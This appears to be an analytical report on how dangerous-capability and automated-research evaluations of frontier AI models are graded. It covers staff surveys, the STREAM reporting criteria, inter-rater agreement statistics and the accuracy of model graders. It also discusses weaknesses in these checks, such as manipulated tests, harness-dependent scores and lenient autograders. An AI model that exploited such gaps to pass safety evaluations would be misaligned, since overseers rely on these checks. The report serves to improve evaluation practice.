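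Outside evaluators have conflicts of interest too. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies because it works with unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing it uses. METR otherwise takes no payment from them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths. If assessors can't avoid such ties, it helps if people with different ties can reproduce their results.

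Automatic measurement does not rule out manipulation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, cites Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars. The company manipulated those tests even though instruments took the measurements.

Developers can also bring discretion back when they interpret the score. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated targets instead of people. Both are fair reasons for doubt, but Anthropic knew before the run that the targets were simulated, so it could have said in advance how much a high score would count.

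A published finding also does not oblige a company to act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) identified 179 findings by outside evaluators that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed the problem without crediting the evaluator, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower.

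### Asking the staff

Opinion has already replaced scores in one area, automated AI research. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on an internal set of research tasks would let it rule out that a model could do a junior researcher's job. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, so Anthropic relied on its survey of 16 employees instead. It set no threshold for the survey beforehand, though it would "broadly expect" many staff in most fields to say yes if a model could do the job.

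The employees' first answers were split, although Anthropic reported a unanimous result. Asked whether the model could replace a junior researcher in their field, 11 said this was unlikely even with three months of work on tools, 3 said it was likely with that work, and 2 said it was already possible. Anthropic went back to the five who had said yes, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only with these five, the number of yes answers could only fall, and any of the 11 who had misunderstood the question in the other direction would not have been corrected.

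METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey with access to its questions. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1%. The survey's title named the safety level the company hoped to rule out, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also learned that one of the five employees never directly answered the question in the follow-up.

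The small sample adds to the doubt. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random from the staff and all had said no, up to about 17% of all staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own test results and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated an important field of research. So an automatic score helped to support a judgement that the survey could not. METR was not entirely free in this review either, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR hopes to remove that veto from future reviews.

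Anthropic changed the procedure for Claude Mythos Preview. Of 18 employees surveyed, 1 thought the model could already replace a junior researcher and 4 gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a follow-up conversation but did not hold one. The trend from Opus 4.6 therefore depends on which Opus 4.6 count is used. The 5 yes answers out of 18 (28%) were a rise from the final count of 0 out of 16 but a slight fall from the 31% in the first answers, although Mythos Preview was by most measures the stronger model.

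For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave more weight to its daily experience with the model than to the survey. The official in charge of its safety policy concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic said of this conclusion that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model does very well on any task that is defined and checkable enough to serve as a formal test. This is gradability bias from a developer's point of view, since the model's remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgement on ambiguous week-long projects, are in work that software can't score.

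Anthropic also reported that technical staff estimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about 4×, compared with having no AI help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that Anthropic had not published the question or said how seriously people had answered it. The meaning matters because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research interprets a gain of L as equivalent to every employee working L times as fast, and estimates the effect with a simple model:

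pace of progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

The first term covers better algorithms, and the second covers larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. At L = 4, the pace is about 1.75 times normal, and at L = 5.3 it would be twice normal. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would need a gain of about 40×, roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research guesses that the true gain is only about 1.55×, which would speed up progress by less than a fifth. It is also unsure of the exponent, and if that were 0.7 instead of 0.55, a gain of 4× would more than double the pace. Redwood Research would like a third party to run such surveys in the same way at every company.

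Staff opinion still has advantages. Anthropic's employees identified weaknesses that the tests had missed, and the company thinks that measuring real effects on its research could be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi complained that the company was now "relying on vibes" but considered every other developer's system worse.

### What STREAM asks of graders

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to draw up STREAM, a set of 28 reporting criteria. A reader gives a developer's report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. STREAM covers only chemical and biological question sets and similar benchmarks. The score measures the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for honestly reporting a bad test.

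The requirements for human and automatic grading are about equally demanding:

| | Human graders | Model graders |
|---|---|---|
| Who grades | Their qualifications, employers, number and recruitment | The model used and any changes made to it |
| How they grade | The instructions, whether graders knew whose work they were marking, how many marked each answer and how they settled disagreements | The instructions, an example prompt and how repeated grades were combined |
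| Whether to trust the grades | A statistic for how closely the graders agreed | Whether anyone compared the grades with those of experts or another model, and the result |

For every test, the developer must also state which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it set those ranges before or after the run. To earn full marks, it must report the number of runs and an uncertainty measure such as a confidence interval. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful figures in most cases, since a single dangerous answer can matter more than a harmless average.

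STREAM does not cover staff surveys, but its questions about human graders can be applied to them. Anthropic disclosed how many people it surveyed for Opus 4.6, how it chose them and how their first answers differed. According to METR, the missing details were mostly about what the participants knew, such as how long they had used the model.

McCaslin and colleagues report that the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, was among those advocating a move from multiple choice to formats closer to real misuse. They note that open-ended questions may measure a dangerous ability better but need more complex rubrics and make grading more subjective. An assessor who follows this advice gives up some of the reproducibility that made automatic scores attractive.

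### One model, two scores

Even when a test is graded consistently, the same model can get very different scores depending on the supporting software it runs with. ARC-AGI-3, an automatically graded reasoning test made up of interactive environments, is an example, although it does not measure a dangerous capability. On 3 September 2026 its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

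ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other companies' models. That is sensible for a ranking, because every model used the same software. An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs the other figure, since an attacker would use whatever software worked best. Standard software lets assessors compare models, but it may also hide part of what each one can do.

The same conflict appears in the task on which Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental software. The model must speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take a person 40 hours. With the standard software, Opus 4.5 reached 252×, Opus 4.6 reached 190× and Mythos Preview reached 399×, so Opus 4.6 appears worse than Opus 4.5. With the experimental software, Opus 4.6 reached 427×, which is higher than all three of those scores.

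Analyzing scores also involves choices. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into an index and compares how fast its models improved before and after a chosen date. Depending on which of three dates it chose, improvement up to Mythos Preview had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. Publishing all the results, as Anthropic did, is better than pretending that one is neutral. STREAM encourages this by asking developers to report scores under alternative test conditions.

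### What a panel could match

Assessors can fix a threshold in advance for an expert panel as easily as for a program. They could decide that a protocol fails if two of three graders find an error that would ruin the experiment, and that a model crosses the threshold if it passes more than a set number of tasks. STREAM gives an invented example of such a procedure, in which five microbiologists train for two hours and three of them grade each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. If the graders disagree, they discuss the answer for 15 minutes, and the assessor drops the question if they still can't agree.

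A regulator could check the panel's work by asking other experts to mark a sample again. In the earlier example of 100 attempts at long tasks, a second panel of three would need 120 hours to regrade ten of them. Its marks would not match the first panel's exactly, and the size of the difference would depend on how well experts agree. Outsiders also couldn't read the most hazardous answers. STREAM lets a developer withhold such details from the public if it shares them with an independent body that vouches for them.

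Trends are harder for a panel to measure because its members and their standards change. To correct for this, the assessor could mix unlabelled attempts by an earlier model into each new batch, and adjust the new scores if the panel marked the old attempts more harshly than before. Adding 20 old attempts would take another 240 hours.

With 100 independent attempts and a success rate of 20%, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%, which is too wide to rank two similar models. Panels do worst when assessors need narrower error bars, because halving the error takes four times as many attempts. In the example, that would raise the cost of panel grading from $180,000 to $720,000, whereas an automatic test would mostly need more computing.

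An inability argument requires less certainty than a ranking, because the assessor only needs to show that success is rare. If the panel correctly failed all 100 attempts, the success rate would probably be below 3%. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't fully independent, so the real limit would be somewhat higher, but the assessor could reduce this problem by using more tasks and fewer attempts at each.

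## Do experts agree well enough to serve as graders?

A panel can support an inability argument only if its members can tell a plan that would work from one that would fail. Usually nobody knows the right answer, so the simplest check is whether experts who grade the same work separately reach the same verdict. Studies of professional work, software and conference papers find that experts agree more often than they would by chance, but one expert's verdict is too noisy to settle a close case. None of these studies involved grading dangerous capabilities.

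### Agreement, chance and reliability

Raw agreement, the share of works on which two graders give the same verdict, can mislead because graders who rarely pass anything will agree most of the time regardless of what they read. If two graders each fail 95% of a model's plans at random, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them.

Chance-corrected agreement measures how far graders improve on that. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

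κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A κ of 0 means that the graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. Two graders who each fail 95% of plans and agree on 95% of them have a κ of 0.47. Cohen's kappa is the usual version for two graders, and Krippendorff's alpha also works for larger panels and ordered scales.

The reliability of scores, such as marks out of ten, is the share of their variation that comes from differences between the works rather than between the graders. If graders err independently, it equals the expected correlation between two graders' scores.

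Averaging several graders raises reliability, because one expert's harshness towards a plan partly cancels another's leniency. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders who each have reliability r:

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If r is 0.4, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the average of six has 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. In the earlier example of 100 attempts that each take four hours to grade, every additional grader adds 400 hours of work.

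| Graders per attempt | Reliability of their average | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 400 | $60,000 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1,200 | $180,000 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 2,400 | $360,000 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 5,600 | $840,000 |

Going from three graders to six doubles the hours and the cost. Raising agreement between graders may be cheaper. If training or a clearer question raised r from 0.4 to 0.6, the average of three graders' scores would have a reliability of 0.82, slightly more than that of six graders at r = 0.4.

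An assessor who only needs the model's average score can also use fewer graders per attempt, since their errors partly cancel across attempts. With r at 0.4, having one expert mark each of 300 independent attempts takes the same grading hours as having three experts mark each of 100, but the average has a standard error about a quarter smaller. Several graders per attempt are worth paying for when a single verdict matters, for instance if one working plan in 100 would cross a threshold.

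These calculations assume that graders err independently and that their errors don't lean in one direction. Both assumptions can fail.

### Professionals comparing professional work

A reliability of 0.4 is realistic for experienced professionals, judging by *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional, and each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted 220 tasks three times and three experts graded every attempt. These 1,980 comparisons per model took more than 1,980 hours of expert time, which is one reason OpenAI also built an automated grader.

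Pairs of experts agreed 70.8% of the time. A verdict counted as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 if they called a tie, so a pair counted as half agreeing when one called a tie and the other had a preference. Patwardhan and colleagues give no chance-corrected figure because they consider the usual statistics less directly applicable to ordered scores like these.

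Assuming a rate of ties allows a rough correction for chance agreement. If graders declare a tie in a share t of comparisons and otherwise favour the model and the human equally often, chance agreement is (1 + t²) / 2. With no ties, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.42. If a fifth of the verdicts are ties, κ is 0.39, and if a third are, it is 0.34. κ also falls if graders favour one side more often. If they preferred the human's work 70% of the time and never declared a tie, chance agreement would be 58% and κ about 0.3.

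GDPval's expert graders were partly judging style, structure and appearance, on which professionals can reasonably differ. A virologist marking a protocol has less reason to care about layout, which might improve agreement. But the virologist has to predict how an experiment would turn out, while a GDPval grader can examine the finished product.

Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. They therefore tend to agree least about the strongest models, which assessors most need them to judge.

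### Testing the graders with work known to be good

Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are right. A study METR published in March 2026 came closer to testing their accuracy, because some of the work its graders were given had already passed a real review.

The study used SWE-bench Verified, the coding test whose answer keys OpenAI later found to be faulty. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the test's twelve software projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, without being told who or what had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

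METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the automatic tests and counted the others as rejected. To check this shortcut, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%).

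METR used this figure to correct the models' results for noise in the reviews. If maintainers accept only 68% of patches known to be good, a model that always wrote equally good patches would also score about 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate, the share of its patches that the maintainers accepted, by 0.68. A model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes by the automatic score and 8 minutes by the maintainers' verdicts. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better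 work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review.

The correction assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, a merge rate of 34% means that (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, of the patches were good, not the 50% that the correction gives. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the same model's adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

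The 68% compares a maintainer's judgment today with that of whoever accepted the patch originally, so it is not quite a measure of agreement between graders either. No two maintainers reviewed the same patch, since METR split the work where a project had two. The maintainers might have rejected good patches because of noise, because the project's standards had risen, or because METR's copy of the old code lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters.

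Whether more graders would help depends on why the maintainers rejected the patches. If the rejections were random, a majority of three maintainers would accept about 76% of the good patches and a majority of five about 81%. If standards had changed, every maintainer would object to the same patches and the acceptance rate would stay near 68%.

A panel that rejects good work also weakens an inability argument. The earlier limit of 3% on the success rate of a model that fails all 100 attempts holds only if the panel recognises every working plan. If it recognises only 68% of them, the limit rises to just over 4%. Assessors can measure how often their own panel recognises good work as METR did, by mixing in work that is known to succeed. For a harmless proxy such as AISI's petunia task, that work could be protocols that other laboratories have already carried out.

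A smaller study from August 2025, in METR's *Research Update*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two software projects. The model passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged without further work. They estimated that the four that had passed would need 26 minutes of repairs on average. All 15 patches had at least three of the five kinds of fault on the reviewers' list, so other reviewers would probably have rejected most of them too.

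Neither METR study tests a dangerous capability, and the maintainers' standard would be wrong for a cyberattack. An attacker doesn't care whether code is well documented or follows a project's conventions, as long as it runs. Graders who applied their usual standards to a model's attack code could fail work that would do real damage.

### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reanalysed the 2014 experiment, in which 22 of 166 papers were accepted by both committees, 101 were rejected by both and 43 received split decisions. The committees agreed on 74% of papers. They would have agreed on 61% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rates, so κ is 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers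 that the other accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 882 papers from 2021. By then the conference received more than five times as many submissions. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% expected by chance, which gives a κ of 0.34. The true κ may be slightly lower, because 118 papers withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews count as agreements. Without them, κ is about 0.31.

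Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variation in reviewers' scores into three parts. Reviewers' shared view of a paper's quality accounted for 1.28 units of variance, each reviewer's general harshness or leniency for 0.24, and each reviewer's individual opinion of the paper for 1.27. After the organisers corrected for harshness, about half of the remaining variation came from individual opinions, so a single reviewer's reliability was about 0.5.

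The Spearman-Brown formula then predicts that the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence consider 0.55 consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviewers. The shortfall may occur because reviewers on the same committee influence each other, so three of them provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

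Discussion barely increased agreement between the committees. In 2021, their average scores correlated at 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and at 0.586 after the reviewers had talked. A panel of biologists who settle their differences in a 15-minute conversation, as in STREAM's invented example, may therefore agree with each other without agreeing any better with another panel. An assessor who wants to report agreement should record the marks before the discussion.

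Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations. This asymmetry is acceptable for an inability argument while models are weak, because the experts only have to recognise bad work, but it becomes a problem when a model's work approaches the threshold.

### Why the Remote Labor Index reports 94%

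In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report much higher agreement. Their test has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Three evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the paid professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average and agreed 94.4% of the time.

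The evaluators agreed that often mostly because the agents rarely succeeded. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95.1% of the time, more often than the real evaluators did. That pass rate is based on majority verdicts, and individual evaluators must have passed slightly more. If each passed 4%, chance agreement would be 92.3% and κ would be 0.27.

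Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators choose between two AI agents' versions of the same project, with a tie as a third option. Raw agreement fell to 56.9%, but agreement expected by chance was only 33%, which gives a κ of 0.36. Corrected for chance, agreement may therefore have been higher than in the other comparison. Evaluators preferred opposite versions in only 5.9% of cases.

A low κ on the pass/fail question doesn't mean that the evaluators were careless. Over a third of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted files. It takes little expertise to reject an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. But the result is weak evidence of how well the evaluators would recognise a success, because they saw so few.

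Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. The best pass rate has since risen to 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale Labs, which helped develop the test, still lists 94.4% agreement on its leaderboard. Mazeika and colleagues published the same figure when the best pass rate was 2.5%, so it may not describe the newer results. If it did hold at a 16.1% pass rate, chance agreement would be 73% and κ about 0.79, far higher than in any of the other studies.

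### What the question does to agreement

The table compares these results. The corrected figures for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index's pass/fail question depend on the assumptions above.

| Test | Question for the graders | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better? | 71% | 50% to 58% | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| NeurIPS 2014 | Should the conference accept this paper? | 74% | 61% | 0.33 |
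| NeurIPS 2021 | Should the conference accept this paper? | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Is this paper good enough for a talk or special mention? | 95% | 94% | 0.08 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Does this paper need an ethics review? | 96% | 95% | 0.11 |
| Remote Labor Index | Would a reasonable client accept this? | 94% | about 92% | about 0.3 |
| Remote Labor Index | Which of two AI versions is better? | 57% | 33% | 0.36 |

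Raw agreement ranges from 57% to 96%, but most of the figures corrected for chance agreement are between 0.3 and 0.4. Raw agreement varies mostly because of how many answers graders can choose from and how rare one of those answers is. A developer could therefore report 95% agreement among its biologists simply because nearly all of the model's plans were bad.

The two lowest figures come from questions where a yes is rare and the standard is vague. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or special mention and the other picked 25, but they had only three in common. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, again with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the ethics result to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. The question "Is this plan dangerous?" has the same weakness, since dangerous plans are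 rare and experts may disagree about what makes a plan dangerous.

Experts can agree more closely when the question is more specific. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI specialists rated how far current AI could automate particular work tasks and how much human involvement the tasks would still need. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for automation and 0.51 for human involvement. The organisers sought more reviews when ratings were too far apart, which may have raised both figures.

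For a virus protocol, an assessor could ask whether it would produce live virus in a competent laboratory and, if not, which step would fail. If two experts name different steps, each can at least check the other's answer. None of these studies changed only the wording of the question while keeping the graders and the work the same, so how much a better question would help is uncertain.

A detailed rubric is another way to make the question specific, but it can raise agreement while making grades less accurate. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for individual projects and found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. AISI's petunia rubric may instead have been too strict, because it required a particular named component. Cortes and Lawrence warn that "Consistency does not imply correctness", and give the example of two committees that agree because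 both choose papers by the number of references.

### Authors judging AI research

The evaluation closest to an end-to-end test of automated AI research had the fewest graders. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

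The authors rejected both papers. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had tested their ideas on small or hand-picked data and drawn conclusions the evidence did not support.

The graders in this design were unusually expert because they had spent months on the same question. The agent also could not look up the answer. But the graders knew that an AI had written the paper, and they had already answered the question their own way. Some were also co-authors of the evaluation. Each paper received a single set of scores, so the study has no statistic for agreement between graders. A thorough review takes days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

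The verdicts are probably sound, because reviewers tend to agree on papers this weak and the faults were basic. A verdict near the acceptance line would be much less reliable. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that another reviewer could easily have rejected an agent's paper if it had scored 4 out of 6.

Experts were less successful at predicting the results. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. The agents fixed all but one of the technical problems themselves. Staff surveys like Anthropic's rely on the same kind of prediction.

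The collaborators also disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame poor reasoning or an early commitment to one idea. The cause affects how soon a better model might succeed, and adding more graders for the two papers would not settle the disagreement.

### Noise and dispute

Graders may disagree because they make random errors, because one noticed something the others missed, or because they hold different views about what counts. Adding graders reliably corrects only for the random errors.

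Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the 203 split papers what had happened, and received answers about 99. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the reviewer thought the other committee had been right. Some splits came from real disputes over the value of a contribution or the seriousness of a weakness. In others, one committee had found an error, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

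A majority vote can overrule the one grader who spotted a fatal error. Suppose each of three experts independently has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle mistake in a protocol. At least one of them will notice it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 50% of the time, no better than a single expert. The panel does better if any grader can raise an error and the others then check whether it is real, since a mistaken objection would otherwise fail a protocol that works.

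Adding more graders does not settle disputes about what counts as dangerous. Suppose 60% of virologists think a novice could follow a protocol that leaves out hands-on details, and 40% think the novice would fail. A panel of three could have a majority for either view. A panel of 100 would reliably split about 60 to 40, but that does not mean a novice has a 60% chance of success.

An experiment could settle that particular dispute by testing whether novices can carry out the protocol, but it couldn't settle how much help is too much. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, one expert may call that a tripling of the risk and another may call it negligible. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much help is acceptable before the grading starts, and biologists have no special authority on that question.

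High agreement can also hide a dispute. The Spearman-Brown formula counts whatever all the graders share, including a shared mistake, as a fact about the work. If an assessor recruits only experts who think tacit knowledge is decisive, the marks will be consistent and the estimate of the danger will be low. A developer could do this unintentionally by hiring graders from one laboratory or rehiring those whose marks best matched everyone else's.

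Each grader's marks can help show whether experts disagree because they hold different standards or because their grading is noisy. Different standards are the probable cause if the same experts side together on plan after plan, while noise is more likely if the sides keep changing. The single agreement statistic that STREAM asks for would not show this pattern, so assessors would have to publish each grader's marks, with names removed.

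## Can language models grade in the experts' place?

Language models can do most of the grading, but experts still have to write the rubrics and check some of the grades. How much expert time this saves depends on how often the experts overturn the model's grades, which they may do more often when the work being graded comes from a strong model.

### How AISI's grader works

AISI's long-form tasks ask a model for complete instructions for a piece of laboratory work. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens long, and Pencharz and colleagues expect an expert would need several hours to write a perfect one. Specialists write a rubric for each task with levels from 0 to 10, each adding requirements to the one below. The grader checks the levels in order until the answer fails a requirement, and the score is the highest level the answer meets in full.

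In the petunia task, the model must explain how to make the plant resistant to a pesticide without the new gene spreading to other plants. An answer earns at least 1 point if it names the enzyme that the pesticide disables and proposes putting a resistant version of its gene into the chloroplast. Chloroplasts are parts of the cell with their own DNA, which petunias inherit from the mother plant, so a gene placed there doesn't spread through pollen. Higher scores require laboratory detail and troubleshooting advice. AISI designed the score to reflect the chance that the protocol would work if someone followed it, and an answer below 5 lacks something essential.

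The grader stops at the first failure, so answers of very different quality can get the same score. For example, two answers that lack the same component might both score 2, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. The grader therefore also awards 1 to 4 points of partial credit for each rubric item an answer contains.

AISI runs the grader ten times on each answer and reports the median score, which limits the effect of an occasional odd grade. But repetition reinforces a mistake that the grader usually makes. If the grader wrongly accepted a flawed step in 30% of runs, the chance of at least six of the ten runs accepting it would be about 5%, compared with 85% if it accepted the step in 70% of runs.

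AISI then picks five answers at random for each task from those that scored 5 or more, and two human experts grade them.

### What the experts overturned

The grader rated 86% of o1-preview's petunia answers as feasible, and 61% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Experts checked a small sample of the answers rated feasible and downgraded more than 70% of that sample. Often the grader had accepted a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the chloroplast) where the rubric required a named one.

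The experts applied the rubric strictly, without using their own discretion. Their verdicts therefore show that the grader misapplied the rubric, but not whether the protocols would have worked. A biologist might know which vector to order without being told, but a novice might not. Pencharz and colleagues suggest either dropping the requirement, if experts agree that it doesn't matter, or stating in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong. They found such problems hard to foresee because the problems tend to appear when newer models write more detailed answers.

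The downgrades could greatly reduce the headline figure. If experts had moved 70% of o1-preview's feasible answers below 5, only about 26% of all its answers would have remained feasible. This is a rough estimate, because an answer can lose points and still score 5, and the rate for o1-preview alone may have differed. The sample was also small. If experts had downgraded four answers out of five, the true rate could have been between 28% and 99%.

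o1-preview and this version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from September and October 2024, so the petunia result is weak evidence about how a current model would do, either as the author of a protocol or as its grader.

### Better models make better graders

PaperBench, OpenAI's benchmark for replicating machine-learning papers, directly compares model graders with human ones. Starace and colleagues collected partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and others adapted from the original authors' code. They graded each replication by hand against its rubric of pass/fail criteria, then had several models grade the same criteria. For each criterion, the model received the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files in the submission.

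They report an F1 score, which combines the share of the grader's passes that were correct with the share of genuine passes it found. A perfect grader scores 1.

| Grader | F1 score | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini because o1 cost more than twelve times as much for almost no gain. o3-mini was right on 83% of criteria, which would mean around 70 wrong verdicts per submission, given an average of about 416 criteria per paper, though wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in the total.

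The errors are probably concentrated in plausible work. If o3-mini wrongly passed 17% of unmet criteria everywhere, even a worthless submission would score about 17%, but four of the six models tested scored 6% or less. Their scores are low partly because a submission without the required script automatically fails most kinds of criteria. Still, missing work is easy to reject, so a grader has more chances to err as models submit more complete attempts. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their grader is less accurate than an expert and doesn't always give the same verdict twice.

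### RAND's biology grader

The test closest to dangerous capability is a 2025 RAND study in which Persaud and colleagues used an automatic grader to mark protocols written by 11 models. The protocols covered common laboratory techniques that someone might use to make a stand-in for a biological threat. In preliminary checks, the grader scored answers about as well as human experts did, but the team called for a more rigorous study before anyone drew firm conclusions.

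A year later, a different RAND team returned to the same questions in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). They used 48 answers that three biologists with doctorates had graded, and treated the average of the three grades as correct. The best autograder, GPT-4.1 with the experts' own rubric, was off by 12% of the scale on average, or 1.2 points on a question with ten rubric items. It graded all 48 answers in 16 seconds for about $0.16.

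The team compared the automated grader with three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college biology. The assistants were off by 18.7% on average, and each took about four hours and cost $240. When the team controlled for differences between individual graders, the automated grader's advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. So the automated grader did at least as well as educated laypeople. To find out whether it matches a biologist, the team would also have to measure how much each of the three experts differs from the other two.

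The 48 answers were also easier to grade because they all came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and a weak model's mistakes tend to be obvious. A current model's protocol might contain one subtle error among forty correct steps, and these answers give little evidence of whether a grader would find it.

Dev and colleagues also tested graders on the logs of AI agents that tried to order DNA from a commercial supplier. GPT-4.1 with a plain rubric was off by 3.8% of the scale. The error rose to 13.3% when a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, and to 18.8% with automatic tuning of the instructions. The cheapest method was also among the most accurate in most of their tests, but they still advise test builders to check the grader against experts in the field before using it.

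### OpenAI's professional grader

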